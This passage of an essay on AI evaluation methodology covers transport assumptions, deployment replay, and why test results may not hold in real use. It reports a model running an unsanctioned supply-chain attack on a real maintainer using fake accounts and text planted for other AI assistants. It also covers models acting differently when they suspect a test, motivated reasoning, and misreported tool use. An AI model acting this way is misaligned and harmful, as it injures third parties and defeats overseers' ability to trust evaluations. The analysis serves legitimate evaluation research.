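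Ung and colleagues get round this by assuming that participation and treatment do not interact. Among people with the same measured features *w*, the average difference between the treatments is the same under both conditions:

E[*Y*(1, *a*) − *Y*(1, *a*′) | *w*] = E[*Y*(0, *a*) − *Y*(0, *a*′) | *w*]

Randomisation gives the difference between treatments for each kind of person in the trial. If people with the same features would respond alike under trial conditions whether or not they joined the trial, that difference also applies to the target population under those conditions. The no-interaction assumption means the difference is the same under usual care, so averaging it over the target population's mix of people gives the overall effect. That average is the ordinary transport formula, so an analyst who ignored trial engagement effects could still have got the right answer.

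If trial conditions raise or lower the outcome by the same amount under both treatments, that amount cancels when we subtract one outcome from the other. This argument works only for the difference between treatments. The outcome of each treatment under usual care remains unknown, because we can't learn from the trial how much its conditions changed the outcome.

In an AI evaluation, *a* is the choice of model, and *s* = 1 means the model is in a test. Suppose testing lowers the rate at which two models break a firm's rules by 3 percentage points. Model A breaks the rules in 2 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of runs in use, while model B breaks them in 5 per cent and 8 per cent. The gap between the models is 3 points in both settings, so the firm would be right to prefer A. But if the firm accepts no model with a rate above 4 per cent, A passes the test and then exceeds the limit in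 use.

A firm that already uses B could estimate how often A would break rules in use. If its records show that B breaks rules 8 per cent of the time, the firm can subtract the 3-point gap and predict 5 per cent for A. A developer with an entirely new product has no such records.

Like effect modification, interaction depends on whether one compares outcomes by differences or by ratios. Ung and colleagues prove a similar result for ratios, but using it requires outcome data from the target population under one of the treatments. Suppose testing cuts every model's rule-breaking rate by 60 per cent instead of by 3 points. A's true rate is then 5 per cent and B's is 12.5. B still breaks rules 2.5 times as often as A, as it did in testing, but the true gap is 7.5 points instead of 3. Ung and colleagues point out that participation and treatment are unlikely to be free of interaction on both scales,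 so a researcher has to decide which assumption, if either, is believable.

In medicine, other trials can help with that decision. Ung and colleagues imagine a statin trial whose patients get better blood-pressure care than they would elsewhere. An earlier trial, HOPE-3, randomly assigned more than 12,000 people to a statin or a placebo, and also to blood-pressure drugs or a placebo. It found no strong evidence that the blood-pressure drugs changed the statin's relative effect, which gives some support for assuming the same relative benefit outside the imagined trial.

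For safety tests where rates are low, it is hard to believe that testing changes every model's rate of rule-breaking by the same number of points. If testing lowers B's rate by 3 points, it can't do the same for a model that breaks rules only 1 per cent of the time in use.

### When models notice tests at different rates

A more serious objection to the no-interaction assumption is that some models recognise tests much more often than others. Suppose model A recognises a test in 80 per cent of test runs and never breaks a rule in those runs, but breaks one in 10 per cent of the runs it does not recognise as tests. Its test result is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent. Model B never recognises a test and breaks rules in 5 per cent of runs, both in tests and in real use. The test results are the same as before, but if neither model mistakes real use for a test, A will break rules in 10 per cent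 of real runs and B in 5 per cent, so the firm would choose the wrong model.

Running more tests of the same kind would only confirm the 2 and the 5. Reweighting the tasks would help only if the evaluator knew which ones let the model recognise that it was being tested.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate of misconduct. A model that thinks the people and computers around it are simulated may attack them more readily, because it believes there is no victim. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore separate two beliefs in their AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Simulation awareness, the belief that the surroundings are not real, may lead a test to overestimate misconduct. Awareness of an alignment test, which checks whether the model respects its limits, may lead to an underestimate. A model can have either belief without the other, and a hacking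 exercise built from simulated machines encourages simulation awareness even when nobody is studying the model's conduct.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's investigation began with a test in which a model wrongly treated a real person as part of the exercise. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, where the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and disabled the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The incident also involved another developer's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes the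 institute's first report, which lists 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two challenges.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by tampering with software the target might use, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas". The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

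The rate of 9 in 43 does not estimate how often a customer's copy would do this, because customers' tasks are different and general-release models have the safeguards that the institute had switched off. According to The Record, the institute said that its design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". But the run does show that a model can cause harm while it believes it is in a simulation.

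Anthropic examined four similar, earlier incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In those cases, the false belief came from the instructions. In the AISI run, internet access was intended, and Mythos 5 reached its conclusion about the maintainer on its own.

### Telling the model that the target is real

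If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to keep the text short enough for the model to read. The researchers edited that summary and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

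They replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. In separate copies, they stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

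The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent. The 25 include replays in which the model only prepared an attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from 25 of 25 when the statements only implied that prohibition. They find even 3 attacks concerning, but the drop means that the model could be stopped within the replay.

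An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 about the situation would have expected it to hold back. Other models had the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

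Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing a task biases the model's view of the facts. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking he was simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers have such files. Another was that the date was 2026, though Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. Less capable models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave them.

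The researchers also point out that every invalid reason they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker support than it seems, because the maintainer was real and mistakes would tend to favour the false conclusion. A replay with a maintainer who really was part of the exercise would show whether the model also makes mistakes that favour believing the maintainer is real, which would stop it attacking.

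The replay has other limits. It was itself a simulation, and Mythos 5 may have suspected this without writing it down. The additions appeared in a summary of earlier work, whereas developers normally put restrictions on a task in the system prompt or the user's request. The experiment also varied what the model knew about its target, not whether it thought someone was testing its conduct. Still, if clear evidence of a real victim made no difference to Mythos 5, evaluators have little reason to dismiss its misconduct in simulations by arguing that it thought nobody could get hurt.

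### How often models recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges. Each challenge had a stated target, and other people and systems were out of scope. As in the replay, another model simulated the environment and the cyber filters were off. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone out of scope, and checked the models' step-by-step reasoning for statements that the tool results were fabricated.

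| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is the hardest of these figures to apply to real use. The model attempted delivery in about 96 of its 300 runs, and in about 33 of the 300 it never stated that its tool results were fabricated. The totals are consistent with it attacking in all of those 33 runs or in none, so its attack rate in them could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Splitting the runs by stated belief would help only partly, because an implausible scenario might make the model suspicious and also make an attack easier or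 harder.

Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its reasoning or by asking it afterwards, and the two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. When researchers later asked an open question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers. The lower figure misses cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that down, while the higher one may include guesses prompted by the question. Neither figure directly measures what influenced the model's actions during the task.

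A third method is to test whether models can tell records of tests from records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports a scaffold for simulated work, and none of the tested models could reliably distinguish its records from real deployment data. Such a scaffold lowers the risk that awareness of being tested distorts a result. However, a later model might be able to tell the difference, and a model that can't name the difference when asked might still respond to it.

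Models also suspect simulations when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. At that rate, models would have this suspicion in about 7,600 of every million real tasks. Testing and use therefore differ in how often models suspect a simulation, and their behaviour when they do has some bearing on deployment too.

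Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. Good conduct by a model that suspects an alignment test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused it. AISI takes this view of its own encouraging results on sabotage. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to undermine safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected their behaviour.

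### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Models that Anthropic released later attacked far less often than Mythos 5 did in the 100 challenges. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, both in their reasoning and when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

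By a rough calculation, test awareness could fully explain Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3 per cent only if the model suspected an alignment test in almost every run. Suppose it would attack in 60 per cent of runs if it suspected nothing, which was Mythos 5's overall rate, and never attacks when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs. If it suspected one in 90 per cent, its attack rate would be 6 per cent, twenty times the observed figure, and something else would have to account for the difference. Evaluators can't settle this by counting stated suspicions, because the model may also have recognised the test without saying so.

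In their stated reasons for not attacking, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. Better training would explain this, but so would a model writing what the examiner wants to read. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 more often cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the model might attack where the obstacles are smaller.

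Two tests of similar conduct rank two OpenAI models in opposite orders. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In UK AISI's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity for the newer model.

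Awareness could explain the reversal if GPT-6 Astra classified OpenAI's test as a check on its conduct and AISI's as a harmless simulation. The published rates cannot establish this, because the two tests also differ in their tasks, their surroundings and what they count as a violation. Whatever the cause, the difference between these two models changed sign from one test to the other. The no-interaction assumption requires that difference to stay the same between a test and real use, and those conditions may differ more than the two tests do.

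Järviniemi and colleagues note that simulation awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, and they suggest that later models may say even more often that they suspect they are in a simulation. If so, more test results will be as hard to interpret as GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent.

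## Which methods can carry a result to a configuration that was not tested?

Suppose the firm in the confidentiality example wants to know how often model A would break its rules, but its evaluator can test only some configurations. She has to assume something about how the model would behave in each of the others. The methods below differ mainly in how much she has to assume and how she could find out that an assumption is wrong.

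### Testing every combination

In a factorial design, an evaluator runs every model in every configuration on every kind of task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* crossed six models with four configurations and four benchmarks, for 96 cells. The confidentiality example has eight cells, from two models, two configurations and two kinds of task. Weighting a model's rate in each cell by that cell's share of the firm's work gives the model's overall rate at the firm, such as the 4.46 per cent found earlier for model A.

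This design needs no assumption about how models and configurations interact, because it measures the interaction. The drawback is that it needs many runs. With 250 runs in each of the eight cells, the estimated gap of 1.38 points between models A and B would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so 2,000 runs in total might not show which model is safer. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the agent cells, so the evaluator should put most of any extra runs there.

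The number of cells also grows quickly. The 32 arrangements of five optional scaffold components would need 128 cells with two models and two kinds of task. An evaluator who can't run that many may run some and estimate the rest by assuming that effects are additive. Suppose she has every result except model A's as an agent on sensitive tasks. Model B's rate on those tasks is 2 points higher as an agent than in chat, so she adds 2 points to A's chat rate of 5 per cent and predicts 7 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

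Even with every cell filled, she needs to know how often each configuration handles each kind of task. The firm's logs may show this, and a software company can see the settings its customers choose. A model's developer usually sees the prompts and tool lists sent to its interface, but not what the customer's software does with the answers. Reynolds similarly says that developers can describe exactly what they tested, while only deployers can sample their own requests and find out whether a mistake reached a client. So one organisation often has the cell results while another has the task frequencies needed to weight them.

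The weights can also go out of date. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, imagine a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging. Users then start to rely on the agent to move code from one system to another. Reweighting can't supply results for the new work, however much data the experiment produced. Likewise, if the firm moves a tenth of its work to a scaffold that the experiment didn't include, the evaluator has no result for that tenth.

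### Treating configurations as a sample

An evaluator who can't test every scaffold might treat the ones she tests as a sample from all those in use. She could then use generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, to estimate how well her conclusions hold for the whole set.

Suppose she scores many models in several scaffolds, with enough runs that chance variation is negligible. Scores then vary for three reasons. Some models are better on average, some scaffolds raise or lower every model's score, and some models suit particular scaffolds. The variance from each source is called a variance component, written σ²ₘ for models, σ²ᵥ for scaffolds and σ²ₘᵥ for the fit between them. If she ranks the models by their averages over *n* scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

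reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵥ / *n*)

The formula omits the scaffold component because a scaffold that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If σ²ₘ is 25 and σ²ₘᵥ is 75, reliability is 0.25 with one scaffold, 0.57 with four and 0.80 with twelve. She can use the formula to calculate how many scaffolds she needs. It also explains why Hardy and colleagues found that extra tasks in the same two scaffolds hardly helped.

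A buyer may care whether a model's average exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 70 per cent, rather than how the model ranks. Scaffolds that shift every model's score then matter too, so the denominator of the reliability coefficient also includes σ²ᵥ / *n*. If σ²ᵥ is 100, reliability with four scaffolds falls from 0.57 to 0.36. Reynolds notes that two investigators can properly draw different conclusions from the same variance components, because they want to generalise to different sets of conditions.

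A reliable average may still be a poor guide to any one configuration. With these figures, a given model's scores vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of √(100 + 75), or about 13 points. A model that averages 60 per cent over all scaffolds could score from 34 to 86 in the one a firm uses. The average might be enough for a company that sells to thousands of firms, but a single firm also needs to know how the model performs in its own scaffold.

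Evaluators test the scaffolds they have, not a random sample of those in use. They usually have few, so their variance estimates are rough, which is partly why the estimate of 0.251 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* was so uncertain. The larger problem is generalizing to a scaffold unlike any in the sample. If every tested scaffold stops after an hour, evaluators can't use the variance among them to predict what happens in one that leaves a model to work unattended for a week.

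Prompts are much easier to vary than scaffolds, so evaluators can estimate a distribution of scores over many prompts. Running 100 prompts on 1,000 questions would take 100,000 answers, but an evaluator can run a random 5 per cent of the prompt-question pairs and predict the rest with a statistical model. A common kind of model gives each question a difficulty and each prompt a quality, and assumes that switching from one prompt to another multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question.

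Suppose a plain prompt gets 90 per cent of easy questions right (odds of 9 to 1) and 50 per cent of hard ones (1 to 1). A wordy prompt gets 75 per cent of the easy questions right (3 to 1), which is a third of the plain prompt's odds. The statistical model applies the same ratio to the hard questions, so it predicts odds of 1 to 3 for the wordy prompt, or 25 per cent, without the evaluator having to run it on them. After filling in the grid, the evaluator can report the median score over the 100 prompts, or the fifth percentile as a warning to customers who will write their own prompts.

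This method fails when a prompt helps with one kind of question and hurts with another. Scaffolds often have such mixed effects, judging by Hardy and colleagues' estimates of task-specific variation, so the method suits rewordings of one instruction better than changes of scaffold. Testing 100 ways of asking a model to answer a question also would not show what it does when the prompt encourages it to call every tool.

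### Replaying real usage

A developer whose earlier model is already in use can test the next one on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off just before one of the old model's replies, and have the new model write that reply instead. Another model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to its real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

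OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or about 7.

It is harder to say whether the forecasts beat a simple guess that nothing will change. These are four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

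| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Replay's forecast was closer to the truth than the old model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, including hate and violent wrongdoing, but it was further off for harassment and emotional reliance. Averaged over all 20, replay scored no better than using the old rate as the guess.

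Williams and colleagues point out that replay gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to foresee these large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't trust the forecast only for those.

Replay did better than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a prediction, replay got the direction right in 12 and the usual test in 7. But most of these cases are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team improved its method after the release and revised its forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts it had registered before release also had a lower average error than the usual test, but the difference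 was not statistically significant.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay software or chance. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

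The old conversations represented the new population well, but the replay's configuration matched the real one less closely. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the replay's software for generating replies differed from the production version, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Replay also makes tests harder to recognise. When asked to sort records, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For several traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent.

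These results cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data, and excluded business accounts, file attachments and everything sent through the API. The API exclusion alone would leave out the bookkeeping agent. Replay also tests only a single reply, with the earlier conversation held fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that its replay estimates describe the model without the other safeguards around it, so the company expects lower rates in real use. Its estimate that 0.056 per cent of GPT-5.5's replies might break the harassment policy therefore applies to a configuration that ordinary users don't get.

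### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things. A new model can't safely repeat last month's tasks on live systems because it might delete a file or send a message, and the files have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the results of tool calls, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

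OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 such tasks with two models. The company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or getting round security controls, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of about half. In OpenAI's targeted test with difficult or impossible tasks, the figures were 0 and 48 per cent respectively. The two results are compatible because they average over very different cases. The replay would be more useful to a company that gives its agents ordinary coding work, and the targeted test to one worried about agents under pressure.

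In 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. The rate was 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which came from a mix of models. To check whether such suspicion could explain the improvement, OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned it. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so stated suspicion is an unlikely explanation, though unstated suspicion could still have contributed.

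Outside evaluators seldom have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but probably too weak to decide between two similar models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the data are less useful for evaluating agents.

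Replaying old conversations does not yet work for rare failures. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Replay also depends on people having already used a similar system. If a new model can control a computer and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no requests that would bring out the new ability.

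### Testing the finished product

A firm can avoid most of these problems by running the product it plans to use on its own work. Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Lawyers review every memo, and other lawyers then count the memos that still have a serious defect. The firm will tolerate a defect rate of 3 per cent.

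One of the 200 termination memos is still defective after review. The defect rate is therefore probably below 2.35 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent interval), and the assistant passes. It fails on notice periods, where 18 of the 200 memos are defective and the lower limit is 5.9 per cent. The lawyers, the software and the area of law are the same in both cases, so a firm that tested only termination clauses would have no warning of the failure on notice periods.

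A firm that already uses one model can test another in the background. Chou and colleagues describe "shadow" evaluations, which run the current and candidate models on the same live inputs but show users only the current model's answer. This works well for text, but a bookkeeping agent would need its own copy of each client's files, because two agents can't both edit the same ledger. Even then, users would still be reacting to the current model when they made their next requests.

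A product test is valid only for the version tested. In Reynolds's example, the firm has no result for a later model or a later edition of the legal database, even though the product would have the same name. A supplier that changes its scaffold every month can make a careful test obsolete before the firm finishes it.

### Bounding what nobody tested

An evaluator can still calculate limits on the overall rate when a configuration has not been tested. In the confidentiality example, model A breaks rules on 1.8 per cent of chat tasks, and an untested agent handles 70 per cent of the firm's work. A's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.54 per cent, if the agent never breaks the rules, to 70.54 per cent, if it breaks them on every task.

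The range is too wide to be useful here, but it narrows as the untested share shrinks. If the agent handled 2 per cent of tasks, the overall rate could not exceed 0.98 × 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 per cent. A firm with a limit of 4 per cent could therefore start using an untested agent on a small share of its work, though an average within the limit would not be very reassuring if the agent's breaches were much more serious.

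To narrow the range further, the evaluator has to assume something about the agent. If it is at most *k* times as likely as chat to break a rule, the upper limit becomes

0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 1.8 × *k*

With *k* = 5, this is 0.54 + 6.3 = 6.84 per cent. She can also calculate how much worse the agent would have to be for the firm to exceed its limit. For a limit of 4 per cent, the factor is about 2.7. This figure may be more useful to the firm, because its staff can discuss whether 2.7 is plausible without agreeing on a value for *k*.

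Experiments give little support for any small value of *k*. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 36 times as high inside DrugAgent as on its own. At that ratio, the firm's upper limit would be 46 per cent. An evaluator who chose *k* = 5 to be cautious would have chosen a value far too small for DrugAgent.

A small test can be more informative than an assumption. If the evaluator ran the agent on 60 tasks drawn at random from the firm's work and found no breaches, she could say with 95 per cent confidence that its breach rate was below 4.9 per cent. The overall upper limit would then be 0.54 + 0.7 × 4.9, or just under 4 per cent.

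### Using knowledge of mechanisms

An assumption is easier to defend if it follows from how the configuration works. Suppose the firm plans to add a filter that reads outgoing messages and that blocked 60 per cent of confidentiality breaches in chat tests. Without the filter, the agent breached confidentiality on 5.6 per cent of tasks in the firm's tests. If the filter blocks the same share of the agent's breaches, the rate for the untested combination will be 0.4 × 5.6 ≈ 2.2 per cent. The prediction fails if most of the agent's breaches involve saving client data to a shared folder, which the filter doesn't read.

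Different mechanisms call for different arithmetic. Suppose the agent can break a rule in any way the chat model can, and can also do so through a bad tool call, which happens with probability *q* regardless of anything else. The agent completes a task without a breach only if it avoids both, so

1 − agent rate = (1 − chat rate) × (1 − *q*)

On sensitive tasks, model A's rate is 5 per cent in chat and 20 per cent as an agent, which makes *q* about 15.8 per cent. Suppose another firm has trickier clients and finds a chat rate of 10 per cent. The formula predicts an agent rate of 24 per cent. Assuming that the agent adds the same number of points everywhere gives 25 per cent, and assuming that it multiplies the rate by the same factor gives 40 per cent. All three assumptions fit the test results perfectly, so an evaluator can choose between them only if she knows how the agent fails.

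Researchers in causal inference have disagreed about how to represent this kind of reasoning. Anders Huitfeldt and his co-authors doubted that ordinary selection diagrams help much when effects differ between populations, and they described ways to carry over such effects that these diagrams don't reveal. Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl replied that these methods depend on a restriction on how causes combine to produce the outcome, which an ordinary diagram leaves out. They argue that with the restriction added, the same results follow from the causal model, which also shows when they fail.

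Both sides need the restriction to be true. In the confidentiality example, an evaluator can check it on routine tasks, where model A's rate is 1 per cent in chat and 2 per cent as an agent. That makes *q* about 1 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent on sensitive tasks. If she had tested the agent only on routine tasks and assumed that *q* was the same everywhere, she would have predicted a rate of 6 per cent on sensitive tasks, when the actual rate was 20 per cent. She could discover the error only by running the agent on sensitive tasks.

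### Joining results from separate studies

Few organisations can do all of this themselves, so an argument about a deployed system usually combines a developer's benchmark with someone else's study of users or reviewers. Reynolds argues that combining two sound studies doesn't necessarily produce a sound argument. In one of his examples, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant documents. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for documents itself. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the reviewed memos are defective, if the product's search misses an important case in 20 per cent of requests and nothing in the memo reveals the gap.

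Reynolds describes how suppliers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries for each. The suppliers had inferred the whole product's behaviour from a property of one component, without a test to support the inference.

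Reynolds's remedy is an audit of each join in the argument. The auditor writes down five things about the endpoint of one study and the starting point of the next, and looks for differences. For the bookkeeping example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Benchmark | Firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model over a bare interface | The agent, plus the senior partner's check |
| Population | Questions written for the test | Jobs from the firm's clients |
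| Conditions | No tools, 2,000 tokens | File access, two million tokens, house instructions |
| Outcome | Answer matches the key | Error remains in the client's accounts |
| Period | The week of the test | The next six months |

Every row differs here, so the firm needs separate evidence for each row before it can use the benchmark score. Reynolds's "object" and "conditions" together cover the model and its configuration in this vocabulary, and his "object" can also include people who check the work.

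If the firm tests the finished agent on its own jobs, it doesn't need to bridge these gaps, because it no longer relies on the benchmark. Reynolds calls this replacement. Replacement doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts real performance, since one product gives the firm only one benchmark score to compare. Someone would have to run several products on the same jobs to learn whether higher scores go with fewer errors.

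A chain can fail even when all five fields match. Suppose two products each draft 100 memos. The product with the lower benchmark score produces 30 defective drafts, of which 27 have invented citations and 3 have missing cases. The product with the higher score produces 10, of which 1 has an invented citation and 9 have missing cases. Reviewers catch every invented citation but only half of the missing cases, so they catch 34 of the 40 defects overall, or 85 per cent.

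Applying that 85 per cent to each product predicts 4.5 defective memos for the low scorer and 1.5 for the high scorer. The real figures are the other way round, because reviewers miss half of 3 defects for the low scorer and half of 9 for the high scorer. Both studies covered the same products, jobs, reviewers and period, and both measured defective drafts correctly. Combining their results still gives the wrong answer because how well review works depends on the type of defect, which the average catch rate leaves out. Reynolds therefore adds two checks. The first is whether the studies' assumptions and effect modifiers are compatible. The second is whether the studies share data, graders or related models, which would make their agreement less informative than it looks.

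An auditor who recorded the type of defect as part of the outcome would have seen the mismatch in the table. But she would have had to suspect beforehand that the type mattered, and the original reports would have had to give defects by type. Reynolds accepts that his audit can't guarantee that anyone has thought of every important difference, and that someone could fill in every field while relying on a poor answer key.

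## What do evaluators, developers and regulators now require?

The most detailed official requirements on configuration are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer one way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

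### What the European code requires of a test

Developers who sign the code promise that their elicitation will cover both the best result an attacker could get and the expected use. It must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", meaning the people who might plausibly cause the harm in question, and "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

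The duty to match expected use covers only products that the developer plans or is considering, and products already built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use. A developer that knew customers were giving its last model control of a web browser would have to test the next one with a browser too, but it probably wouldn't have to copy each customer's instructions. The chapter also concerns only large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, so it doesn't cover how often a bookkeeping agent misstates an account.

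Tests also need external validity, meaning that their results represent behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". Listing the differences is a necessary start, much like placing the nodes in a selection diagram, but it doesn't establish how much each difference changes the result.

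In a risk assessment, "model" covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer therefore can't base its assessment only on the safest configuration it sells.

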